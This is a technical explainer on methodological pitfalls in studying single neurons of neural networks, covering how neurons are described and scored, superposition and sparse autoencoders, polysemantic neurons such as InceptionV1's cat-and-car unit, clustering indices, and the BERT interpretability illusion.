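# Methodological pitfalls in neuron-level interpretability: mixed neurons, truncated activations, missing controls and misleading scores

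## How researchers study single neurons

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a text or a picture, into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. Its smallest working part is the neuron, which computes one number from the numbers it receives. Training sets the constants in that arithmetic, and no engineer decides what a particular neuron responds to. Neuron-level interpretability is the attempt to find this out after training. Researchers look for the inputs that make a neuron output a large number, describe what those inputs have in common, and check how the neuron affects the network's output.

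Researchers have studied single neurons for about as long as modern deep learning has existed. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace the practice to Zeiler and Fergus, who in 2014 visualized what the units of an image network had learned, and to Karpathy, Li and their co-workers, who soon afterwards examined recurrent language networks by hand. They found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets, line length and negation. Much of the motive today is safety. OpenAI pointed out in its 2023 announcement, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, that a model's outputs alone may not reveal whether it relies on biased shortcuts or deceives. Nobody can examine hundreds of thousands of neurons by hand, so language models now do much of the examination.

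### The neuron and its output vector

Most of this work concerns the transformer, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each token, the residual stream. Every layer adds to that list twice. An attention block brings in information from other tokens, and then an MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron") processes each token's list separately. In the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, layer $i$ updates the residual stream $r$ by

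$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)},$$

where $a$ is the attention block's contribution and $m$ the MLP block's. After the last layer the model converts the running total into a score for every possible next token.

The neurons sit in the middle of the MLP block. Let $x$ be the residual stream at one token, rescaled to a standard size. A plain neuron has an input vector $w_{\text{in}}$ and an output vector $w_{\text{out}}$, each as long as $x$. Leaving out a constant offset, its activation is

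$$h = \text{ReLU}(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x), \qquad \text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z).$$

The dot product is large when $x$ points in much the same direction as $w_{\text{in}}$, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The neuron then adds $h \cdot w_{\text{out}}$ to the residual stream. The block's output $m$ is the sum of these contributions from all the neurons in the layer.

Many recent models use a gated neuron instead, which has a third vector, $w_{\text{gate}}$. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, give the formula for the SwiGLU version, found in the Llama, Mistral and Qwen models among others:

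$$h = \text{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x) \times (w_{\text{in}} \cdot x), \qquad \text{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Swish is a smoothed ReLU. If the gate's dot product is 3, Swish returns about 2.9, and with a second dot product of 2 the activation is about 5.7. If the gate's dot product is −10, Swish returns almost zero, so the activation is also close to zero unless the second dot product is very large. The second dot product can be negative, so a gated neuron can also have a strongly negative activation, in which case it subtracts its output vector.

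In both designs, only the number $h$ changes from token to token, because the vector $w_{\text{out}}$ is fixed once training ends. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, therefore interpret a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector". A steering vector is a vector that researchers add to the residual stream to change a model's behaviour in a particular way.

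A full account of a neuron therefore has to cover both the texts that make $h$ large and the effect of adding $w_{\text{out}}$, because neurons that fire on the same texts can have different effects. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that fires on full stops, which might help the model capitalise the next word or might add one to a count of sentences.

### Three units under one name

Papers have used "neuron" for three different things: the intermediate activations $h$, the coordinates of the MLP block's output $m$, and the coordinates of the residual stream $r$, also known as the hidden state. Arithmetic shows how far apart the first two are. In GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, each layer has 6,400 intermediate activations and 1,600 output coordinates, and coordinate $j$ of the output is

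$$m_j = \sum_{k=1}^{6400} h_k \, (w_{\text{out},k})_j .$$

Every output coordinate therefore combines all 6,400 neurons. A residual stream coordinate combines even more, since it adds up the contributions of every earlier layer.

Researchers also have a reason to expect more meaning in the intermediate activations than in the output coordinates. The nonlinear function (ReLU, or Swish with its gate) acts on each intermediate activation separately, which makes training somewhat more likely to align useful distinctions with single units. Coordinates with this property are called a privileged basis. Nothing in the MLP's final step has the same effect on the output coordinates.

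Arora and colleagues measured how much it matters whether researchers treat intermediate activations or output coordinates as neurons. They gave Llama 3.1 8B sentence openings such as "The parents", which should be followed by "are" rather than "is", and ranked the model's internal units by their estimated effect on the choice of verb. They then counted how many of the top-ranked units they had to leave running, with all the others fixed at their average values, for the model to keep favoring the correct verb. They needed about one-hundredth as many intermediate activations as output coordinates. Earlier work had used output coordinates as the "neurons" when comparing them with newer methods, so part of neurons' bad reputation comes from tests that did not use intermediate activations.

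Some researchers still use the word "neuron" loosely. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) makes a single claim about "each neuron or residual stream coordinate", as if evidence about one would apply to the other. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses the word only for a unit of the MLP's intermediate layer, measured after the nonlinearity, which is the preferable usage.

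### A study from start to finish

In the best-known neuron study, an OpenAI paper from May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL (48 layers of 6,400). Both models have since been superseded, but researchers still use the procedure. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) applies the same scoring method with a Gemini model in place of GPT-4.

A study begins with a probing dataset, the collection of inputs on which the researchers will record the neuron's activations. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, report that the OpenAI team took 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each from GPT-2's training data. That is about 3.8 million tokens, and the model produces one activation per neuron for each of them. (Accounts differ a little: the lecture notes of Atkinson and Feucht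 (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, give 50,000 excerpts.)

Each neuron has 3.8 million activations, too many for a person to read, so the researchers ranked the excerpts by their highest activation and kept the top ones. They gave GPT-4 five of these per neuron, or one in every 12,000 excerpts, formatted as a column of tokens with their activations alongside. They had found that strongly activating excerpts led to better descriptions than random ones.

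GPT-4 used those five excerpts to write a description, a short statement of which inputs make the neuron fire, such as "days of the week" or "color-related words." The layout of the excerpts and activations can affect the result. Lee and colleagues replaced the column of numbers with the plain excerpt, followed by a list of the tokens on which the neuron fired most strongly. This raised the average score from 0.17 to 0.21 when the older GPT-3.5 wrote the descriptions, but made no significant difference when GPT-4 wrote them.

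Bills and colleagues scored each description by how well it predicted the neuron's activations. They gave the description and some new excerpts, without activations, to a second copy of GPT-4, called the simulator, which estimated how strongly the neuron would fire on each token. The score was the Pearson correlation between the estimates and the true activations, which measures how closely the two rise and fall together. It is 1 if one is an exact increasing linear function of the other and 0 if they have no linear relation. Correlation ignores scale, so a simulator whose estimates are all half the true values still gets a perfect score.

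Most neurons fire rarely, so a handful of random excerpts may contain no firing. The team therefore reported scores on both random excerpts and a mixed sample. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, describe the mixed sample as ten excerpts, five with top activations and five random ones. This top-and-random sampling also has a weakness, because ten excerpts seldom include the cases that would show that a description is too broad.

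The results were still modest. OpenAI reported over 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8, but acknowledged that the vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly. Huang and colleagues put the number of neurons scoring at least 0.8 at about 1,700, roughly half a percent of the total. Atkinson and Feucht reported an average top-and-random score of 0.147 in layer 10.

Other researchers score a description as a yes-or-no claim about when the neuron fires. Precision is the share of inputs matching the description on which the neuron does fire. Recall is the share of the neuron's firings that the description covers. The research group EleutherAI illustrates the difference with a unit that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose a test set contains the word "stop" 100 times, 12 times after "don't" and 8 times after "won't". The description "the word stop" covers all 20 firings,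 so its recall is 1, but its precision is only 0.2. The description "stop after don't" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.6. F1 combines the two into one number, their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

It stays low if either part is low. The broad description gets 0.33 and the narrow one 0.75.

### Changing the neuron

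The methods described so far only observe neurons, and a neuron may fire reliably on years without the model using that activity. Huang and colleagues therefore distinguish information that a network encodes from information that it uses. To tell the two apart, researchers intervene. In ablation, they replace a neuron's activation with another value while the model runs and measure how the output changes. The replacement can be zero, the neuron's average over a dataset, or its value on a different input. Zero is the simplest choice, but if a neuron's activation is rarely near zero, setting it to zero may push the rest of the network into a state that never occurs in normal use.

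Researchers can make the most precise prediction when they copy a neuron's value from one input to another. Huang and colleagues use the prompt "The year after Y is", where Y is a year. If a neuron represents Y, then copying its value from a run on 2000 into a run on 2023 should make the model output 2001 instead of 2024.

Bills and colleagues had a version of this test too, ablation scoring. They replaced the neuron's true activations with the simulator's estimates and measured how far the model's next-token probabilities moved, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), a standard distance between two probability distributions. They then compared that shift with the one caused by fixing the neuron at its average:

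$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{\text{average JSD with simulated activations}}{\text{average JSD with the mean activation}}.$$

A score of 1 means that the simulated neuron works as well in the model as the real one, and a score of 0 means that the description does no better than a constant. The calculation took a lot of computation, and the team relied mostly on correlation, which it judged a reasonable substitute. As a result, nearly all of the published scores concern what makes a neuron fire rather than its effect on the model.

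### The turn to sparse autoencoders

One explanation for such low scores was that many neurons seemed to be polysemantic, or responsive to several unrelated things. The leading hypothesis for why, called superposition, was that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by spreading them across overlapping groups of neurons. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, October 2023) described a neuron in a small language model that fired on a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Under the superposition hypothesis, the single neuron is the wrong unit to describe, so a better description of it would not help much.

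Their alternative was the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite the activations of the first as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. If $\mathbf{x}$ now stands for the activations of all the neurons in a layer, the SAE approximates it as

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\, \mathbf{d}_i .$$

Each $\mathbf{d}_i$ is a learned direction called a feature. Its strength on the current input is $f_i(\mathbf{x})$, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the total strength of the features, so that most are zero on any one input. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on a layer of 512 neurons and found the features easier to interpret than the neurons. By mid-2024 researchers had extended the method to models with billions of parameters.

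An SAE must be trained, and it reproduces the original activations only approximately, so its dictionary misses part of what the model computes. Shone and Dunlap (2026) observe in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that few interpretability tools work with neurons today, and that most use learned features like an SAE's, directions in the residual stream, or separate models that describe activations in words. However, Nick Cammarata, who had the initial idea of using GPT-4 to explain neurons and has since moved to the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in an informal research essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, that the field misread the evidence that led it to turn away from neurons.

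### Where the errors enter

Whether a neuron looks meaningful depends partly on the neuron and partly on the choices researchers make during the study. Each stage has its own typical mistakes.

| Stage | How an error enters |
|---|---|
| Choosing the unit | The study tests output or hidden-state coordinates and draws conclusions about neurons, or it expects a single meaning from a neuron that has several. |
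| Choosing the inputs | One kind of text suggests a meaning that another kind would contradict, or a short excerpt cuts off the earlier words that made the neuron fire. |
| Recording activations | The analyst keeps the positive activations and drops the negative ones. |
| Collecting top examples | A few extreme firings stand in for thousands of weaker ones. |
| Writing the description | A person or a model finds a theme in five excerpts, and the study has no negative control, such as a random direction or an untrained network, to show how easily themes turn up by chance. |
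| Scoring the description | The sample contains too few inputs that could expose a wrong or overly broad description. |
| Removing weak activations | A small average change in the output conceals a large loss on particular tasks. |
| Changing one neuron | The replacement value is one that the network never normally encounters, or other neurons make up for the loss. |
| Counting interpretable neurons | Research groups apply different definitions and cutoffs, then compare the percentages as if they measured the same thing. |

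## Neurons that respond to several unrelated things

The easiest neuron to study would have a single function that can be described in one line. Barez and colleagues give the example of a neuron for the word "blue". Its activation is large whenever the current token is "blue" and close to zero otherwise, and changing the activation shifts the model's output towards or away from blue things. A polysemantic neuron instead responds to two or more things that seem unrelated.

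Barez and colleagues also state a stricter definition of a polysemantic neuron. Its activation must be large on inputs that contain either of two distinct concepts, $c_1$ and $c_2$, and intervening on those activations must change the model's behaviour in connection with both. Suppose a neuron fires on Korean text and on academic citations, but ablating it affects only what the model writes in Korean. The neuron is polysemantic in the loose sense but not the strict one.

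Neither definition specifies what counts as one concept. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct unit of information that recurs across contexts, and people may have no word for it. Shone and Dunlap examined a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active both in a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both prompts, the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John", so it looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs but not when judged by its output. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Tigges and colleagues also argue that the label "polysemantic" can depend on where a researcher sets the boundaries of a concept, although they accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

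### One label for two roles

Researchers usually give each neuron a single description, which can score well even if it misses one of the things a polysemantic neuron responds to. Suppose a neuron fires on 600 recipes and 400 court rulings, and every recipe activates it more strongly than any ruling. A description based on the top five examples will be "recipes". If the neuron fires on every recipe in the dataset, this description has a precision of 1, a recall of 600/1,000, or 0.6, and an F1 of 0.75.

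EleutherAI's "stop after don't" had the same scores as "recipes", but it missed only "stop" after "won't", a close variant of the same behaviour, while "recipes" misses an unrelated role. F1 does not distinguish between these omissions. A broader label, such as "formal writing", would cover both roles but have lower precision, as "the word stop" did.

A random sample of firings would quickly reveal the missing role, since the chance that ten random firings are all on recipes is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. An ablation test of the label "recipes" probably would not reveal it. Ablating the neuron on recipes could change the output as expected, and researchers who had never seen the neuron fire on court rulings would have no reason to test them.

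### Why neurons look mixed

The leading explanation, superposition, starts from a shortage of neurons. A network can store three concepts in two neurons if it gives each concept its own direction in the plane, 120 degrees apart:

$$\mathbf{d}_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad \mathbf{d}_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\ \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad \mathbf{d}_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\ -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right).$$

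A later layer reads concept $i$ by taking the dot product with $\mathbf{d}_i$ and setting negative results to zero. When only concept 1 is present, the three dot products are 1, −½ and −½, so the later layer reads 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. When concepts 1 and 2 are both present, each is read at half strength, so the scheme works well only if the concepts rarely occur together. An analyst who looked at the second neuron alone would find that concept 2 makes its value positive and concept 3 makes it negative, with no reason for the pairing. As layers get larger, the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows much faster than the number of neurons, so larger layers can represent many more concepts.

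If this is what networks do, the concepts that share a neuron may be unrelated, and some later part of the network must read out the combination. Mixed neurons alone are weak evidence for this, as the title of the Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* suggests. For example, a network could represent two concepts with two neurons, using the directions $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$. These directions are perpendicular, so the concepts never interfere and the network has enough dimensions for both, yet the first neuron responds equally to each concept.

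There are also theoretical reasons to doubt that superposition affects neurons in particular. *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) expects something like it in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater. Linsefors argues that superposition in the MLP neurons as well would add too much noise from interference, and that the work of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the gain. Linsefors also offers one piece of evidence, which is that VPD, a method for splitting a network's weights into components, finds fewer active components in the MLP blocks than there are neurons.

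A neuron may instead appear mixed because it represents one broad category and the analyst has names only for narrower ones. This explanation is plausible but easy to abuse, since any two objects have some property in common. It becomes testable when the analyst can use the proposed category to predict how the neuron will respond to new inputs. For example, if a neuron that fires on lemons and taxis really detects yellow, it should fire on a canary but not on a black taxi.

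Cammarata attributes most of the apparent polysemanticity that remains in current models to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron begins to respond to neighbouring cases, and then to the neighbours of those cases. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would call the neuron a random mixture. Researchers can check this explanation by following a neuron through copies of the model saved during training. Under superposition, they would expect some unrelated concepts to appear without intermediate steps connecting them.

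Recursive generalization explains why one neuron responds to several things, but a single label still doesn't fully describe the neuron. A neuron that responds to both "iy" and "do it yourself" can still be polysemantic under the strict definition, and the description "iy" still misses some of its firings. However, an analyst who knows the first role can hope to find the second by searching among related inputs.

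Some apparent mixtures also come from the analysis tools. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* that seemed to respond to several unrelated things. It often fired because "boat" was about to come next, but the tool missed this because it looked only at the preceding text. For image networks, researchers long relied on feature visualization, which starts from a meaningless image and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase a neuron's activation. The result may contain whatever raises the activation most easily, including details that matter little in real photographs.

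### The cat-and-car neuron

The best-known mixed neuron, 4e:55, belongs to InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, and responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata helped to make the example famous and now considers it a mistake. The technology journalist 高 (2026) reports in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* that Cammarata's team constrained feature visualization to stay close to the activations that real images produce, and also looked at what drives the neuron negative. They concluded that it detects a V shape. Pointed fox faces, jets of flame and the V-shaped spray of a fireboat activate it, while round faces, balls and wheels drive it negative. A proposed category should predict new cases like these. The wheels are especially strong evidence against the car interpretation, because a neuron that stood for cars would be unlikely to respond negatively to part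 of a car.

Cammarata also reinterprets the circuit that introduced superposition to the field. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a car detector whose signal appeared to spread into a group of dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network was storing "car" in a combination of dog neurons, for later layers to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. By his account, the supposed dog neurons detect symmetrical objects that face the camera, and they feed into separate circuits for cars and dogs. Training images contain far more dogs than cars, which is why feature visualization kept producing dogs. Cammarata knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

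In his largest experiment, Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with architectural improvements that engineers had since developed to help deep layers learn, keeping the model's size and training data the same. Researchers could interpret almost none of the last layer's neurons in the original network, but he judges 99–100% of those in the retrained one easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly legible. The smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had a neuron for each kind. When he retrained the original architecture, the late layers were messy again, but even the least legible neurons he could find had come to respond to related concepts, not unrelated ones.

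高 also describes a more extreme test, in which Cammarata cut an early layer, 3b, from 480 neurons to 10 and trained the network from scratch. InceptionV1 has no residual stream through which information could bypass the layer. All ten neurons were interpretable, although superposition would seem to predict ten uninterpretable mixtures. One of them, for curves and rings, replaced ten earlier detectors for curves at different angles.

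A defender of superposition can reply that the theory never predicted mixed neurons in that layer, because superposition works only when concepts rarely occur together, and nearly every photograph contains curves at many angles. A network with too few neurons for such common features should merge them or drop some, which is what happened. The retrained networks of different sizes are a better test, because different kinds of car seldom appear in the same picture. The defender would ask how well the small networks still distinguish these kinds, since if a network with one car neuron can do so, combinations of neurons must carry the difference.

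Such a combination would not have to be superposition. A neuron for cars and a neuron for open roofs could together mean "convertible", and an analyst could work that out from what each neuron means, which would not be possible in superposition. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how often the meaning of a combination follows from the meanings of its neurons. Cammarata regards the importance of combinations as an open question, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which also quotes sceptics. One of them, Chris Potts of Stanford University, considers the essay little more than a hunch.

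The defender can also point out that the improved InceptionV1 is a different network. Its better architecture may have let it use its neurons more efficiently and so removed the shortage that produced superposition in the original. Keeping the size constant does not rule this out. The defender can also cite older evidence from the original network. Gorton (2024) trained SAEs on the early layers of InceptionV1, using five billion activations, and presented an interpretable feature from each layer. That result is compatible with superposition but does not require it, since an SAE can also find a meaningful direction where the neurons are interpretable. Cammarata's comparison, as 高 reports it, found that SAE features responded several times more broadly than the original neurons.

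Cammarata has the better case on the two classic examples, because the V-shape interpretation covers images that "cats and cars" does not, and superposition needs a later neuron to read the combination. The retraining experiment shows that a late layer need not be full of mixtures at that size, but it does not show what caused the mixtures in the original network or how much information the combinations hold.

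### Testing whether a neuron's inputs form separate groups

People can disagree when they judge by eye how mixed a neuron is, so some researchers have tried to measure it. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (Gupta and Kumar, 2025) scores how clearly a neuron's top examples fall into separate groups. Gupta and Kumar studied channels in ResNet-50, another image classifier. A channel computes the same function at every position in the image. The channels they used in the last stage are outputs that also carry forward the results of earlier blocks, so they resemble coordinates of the residual stream more than the hidden neurons of an MLP.

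For each channel, Gupta and Kumar collect the 50 image patches with the highest activations. They convert every patch into a list of 512 numbers with CLIP, a model that places images and texts in a common space, so that similar content gets similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then divides the patches into two, three, four or five clusters, and the researchers keep the division with the best average silhouette. For one patch, the silhouette is

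$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)},$$

where $a$ is its average distance to the other patches in its own cluster and $b$ its average distance to those in the nearest other cluster. A patch with $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.5$ gets 0.6.

A positive silhouette score is weak evidence of separate groups on its own. K-means always returns as many clusters as the user requests, whether or not the data have gaps, and it places the boundaries to make the clusters compact. If many points are spaced evenly along a line, cutting the line in the middle gives two clusters with an average silhouette of about 0.63. Trying several numbers of clusters and keeping the best raises the score further. Clustering top examples will therefore always produce groups, and a language model can usually generate a name for each. The score should be compared with a null, which is the score the same procedure gives on data without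 separate groups.

Gupta and Kumar combine the silhouette, $S$, with two other measures. $Q$ is the normalized mutual information between the clusters and the dataset's image categories: 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they match perfectly. $D$ measures how clearly each cluster has a name. CLIP compares the cluster's average with 1,602 short texts, and $D$ is the gap between the best match and the runner-up, averaged over clusters. The researchers compute each measure on 20 null samples as well, express the real value as a number of standard deviations above the null average, and convert that into a score between 0 and 1. The Polysemanticity Index (PSI) is the product

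$$\text{PSI} = \hat{S} \cdot \hat{Q} \cdot \hat{D}.$$

At chance level, each of the three parts is 0.5 and their product is 0.125. Because the parts are multiplied, a channel needs high values on all three to score well.

Gupta and Kumar report that the index separated real channels from null data almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.987 for the last stage of the network and 0.940 for the stage before it. AUROC is the probability that a random real channel scores higher than a random null one. The paper's running text gives 0.599 for the last stage, which disagrees with its table. Channel 1680, which scored high, split its patches 54 to 46 between column-like structures and foliage. Channel 1721 fired consistently on dog faces and scored lower.

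The null for $S$ has a serious problem, however. Gupta and Kumar describe it as a random rotation of all the patch vectors. The silhouette depends only on distances between points, which a rotation leaves unchanged. The rotated data therefore have the same clusters as the real data, and $\hat{S}$ should stay near 0.5. Yet they report an AUROC of 1.000 for $\hat{S}$ alone in the last stage, and explain it by saying that rotation destroys the structure. Their description of the null and this result cannot both be correct, so the silhouette result needs to be recalculated with a null that does remove clusters. One option is to draw points from a single Gaussian with the same mean and spread as the real patches.

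The index also doesn't measure whether the clusters are unrelated. It could give a high score to a neuron that responds to dogs, because two breeds would form separate clusters, match different image categories and have clear names. The paper found that polysemanticity increases with depth, with the median score in the last stage above the 75th percentile of the stage before. But later channels respond more to whole objects, which image categories and CLIP texts have names for, while earlier channels respond more to textures. This difference may explain part of the increase.

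Gupta and Kumar also tested the clusters by editing images. For ten high-scoring channels, they took an image that activated the channel and replaced its most activating patch. A patch from the same cluster raised the activation by 0.15 on average, relative to the channel's typical range. A patch from the channel's other cluster lowered it, as did a patch from an unrelated channel. Pasting the matching patch elsewhere in the image had almost no effect on the activation at the original position. The drop with the other cluster is puzzling, because a channel that responds to columns or foliage should respond to either patch. The surrounding image may matter, or one cluster may be a much weaker trigger. The test covers only what activates the channel, so it does not establish the effect on the network's behaviour that the strict definition requires.

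The index is also too unstable to classify individual neurons. When Gupta and Kumar used 40 patches per channel instead of 50, the new ranking of channels had a correlation of only 0.42 with the old one. With a different text encoder, the correlation for $D$ was about 0.21.

### Splitting a language neuron into modes

Finding that a neuron has two roles is useful only if its description covers both. In the recipe example, adding "court rulings" as a second description would raise recall from 0.6 to 1 without lowering precision. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) automates this for language models. It collects the texts from chatbot conversations and web pages that activate a neuron most strongly, and a language model drafts a deliberately broad description that keeps every plausible cue. A second step splits the draft into single conditions that can each be true or false. Software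 then clusters the conditions by meaning, and each cluster is a mode, or proposed role of the neuron. For one neuron, the modes included causation and the use of prepositions.

The system then improves the description of each mode separately. It scores the description on new texts, using a correlation similar to the one Bills and colleagues used, and asks a language model to revise the wording based on earlier attempts and their scores. The gains level off after about five rounds.

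| Model | Average modes per neuron, by layer | Score before revision | Score after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.5–5.5 | 0.33–0.46 | 0.39–0.52 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.2–2.5 | 0.45–0.60 | 0.55–0.66 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.3–2.4 | 0.46–0.49 | 0.56–0.59 |

Revision helps, raising scores by roughly 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer tested. The number of modes is harder to interpret because the software clusters phrases from a drafted description, not the neuron's firings. A drafter told to keep every cue will produce many phrases, and a wordier draft can produce more modes from the same neuron. To learn whether Llama's neurons really have about five roles each, researchers would have to run the same procedure on randomly chosen texts and on neurons with one known role. If those also produced four or five modes, the count would reflect the procedure.

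Tigges and colleagues group the firings by mechanism instead. They trace which earlier neurons caused a firing and which later neurons it affected, and assign firings with similar connections to the same mode. In a Qwen model, they found that most neurons have either a single mode or one whose effects far outweigh the others'. A neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. This approach comes closer to the strict definition of polysemanticity, because two topics count as separate roles only if the network handles them differently. Researchers can then intervene on each mode separately. For the recipe neuron, they would run one ablation test on recipes and another on court rulings, each measuring the output that the proposed role should affect.

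## How the choice of texts and context length changes a neuron's apparent meaning

An analyst who recorded the recipe neuron's activations only on cookbooks would not discover that it also fires on court rulings. Every description of a neuron depends in this way on the dataset used to probe it. The error can be worse than a missing role, because the same neuron can seem to have a clear but different meaning in each of several datasets.

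### One unit, three meanings

The best-known case involves BERT, a 2018 Google language model that represents sentences as lists of numbers. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, gave the model 624,712 sentences from four corpora: 164,246 questions from Quora, 58,645 Wikipedia sentences from a question-answering dataset (QNLI), 203,736 sentences from a random subset of Wikipedia, and 198,085 from online novels.

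They then looked at the sentences that most strongly activated a unit they called neuron 221. In the Quora corpus, these were questions about the meaning of songs, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel". In QNLI, they were sentences that opened with a date and reported an event, such as an air battle over London in September 1940. In the novels, they were sentences in which characters took something out of a briefcase, pocket or coat. Someone who saw only one of these lists could have described the neuron confidently, with no hint of the other two patterns.

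To find out how common this was, the researchers showed annotators sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the top ten sentences for a randomly chosen unit, the top ten for a random direction (a mix of all the units in random proportions, used as a negative control), or ten random sentences from one of the corpora. Two annotators judged each set, knowing which corpus the sentences came from but not whether they were top-ranked or random.

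| Sentences shown | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a unit | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The patterns were also about equally strong for units and random directions, covering an average of 6.8 and 6.9 of the ten sentences, respectively. The researchers counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per unit across the four corpora.

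A recent review, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), points out that the study gives no confidence intervals. A standard calculation gives 95% ranges of roughly 61–91% for units, 66–91% for random directions and 5–31% for random sentences. The difference between top-ranked and random sentences is therefore well supported. The study is too small to prove that units and random directions are equally legible, since their true rates could differ by about 20 percentage points. But if random directions produce themes this often, an analyst learns little about a unit by finding a theme in its top sentences.

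### Why the themes appear

Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes: the corpora are narrow, BERT places similar sentences close together, and people see patterns that aren't there.

A simple classifier could identify a sentence's corpus from BERT's representations with high accuracy, so each corpus occupies its own region of the representation space. Suppose that a unit measures how far a sentence lies along one direction in this space. If similar sentences lie close together within each region, the Quora questions farthest along that direction may all be about songs, and the farthest sentences from novels may all describe someone emptying a pocket, even though the direction represents neither topic.

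Activation levels can also differ between corpora. When the researchers compared the top ten sentences from two corpora for the same unit, the activation ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the rest, every top-ten sentence from one corpus activated the unit more strongly than any of the top ten from the other. A top example from one corpus may therefore be unremarkable in another.

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which BERT could represent a concept such as mathematics. A global concept has a direction that leads to more and more sentences about mathematics from any starting point. A dataset-level concept has a direction that works only within the region that one corpus occupies. A local concept is a cluster of sentences about mathematics, with no direction that leads to more and more of them. Only a global concept justifies a description that doesn't name the corpus.

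They looked for such directions by sorting each corpus into five equal groups by a unit's activation and checking whether a word became steadily more or less frequent across the groups. In a single corpus, chance would produce a steady trend for 1.7% of unit-word pairs, but 23–30% had one. Only 1.9% of pairs had a steady trend in all four corpora. That is still far more than chance would produce across four corpora, so BERT does have some global directions. Common words such as "can", "is" and "was" showed these consistent trends most often.

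The evidence for local clustering is weaker. The researchers compared the distances among a unit's top sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours in the full space. The two matched better for units that annotators had found meaningful, with an average overlap score of 0.026 against 0.010. They conclude that the patterns come mainly from clustering, but a difference between two averages does not show how much clustering contributes. A few odd sentences also recurred across many lists. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was a top example for 56 units, and the most unusual 1% of Quora questions supplied 48% of all top examples in that corpus. Removing the odd sentences did not eliminate the illusion.

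The annotators themselves varied a great deal. One found 23 patterns in 40 directions, while another found 40 patterns in 25.

### How far the BERT result applies to MLP neurons

The units in this study were the 768 coordinates of BERT's final hidden state, read at a marker that opens every input. Unlike MLP neurons, these coordinates are not a privileged basis, so there was little reason to expect any one of them to be more meaningful than a random direction. Arora and colleagues found that describing a model's computation takes about as few MLP neurons as SAE features, which random directions would be unlikely to match. Bolukbasi and colleagues looked only informally at two earlier layers and did not test MLP neurons. Even so, Shone and Dunlap list the study among the findings that turned researchers away from neurons.

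The dependence on the corpus is more likely to carry over, because it requires only a narrow set of inputs and a ranking by activation. Image networks provide some evidence. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) labelled 123 units of a scene classifier with NetDissect, a program that matches a unit's activations to the labelled objects in a set of images. They did this with two image collections, ADE20k and Pascal, and 60 of the units got very different labels. Unit 239 was labelled a pool-table detector with one collection and a horse detector with the other.

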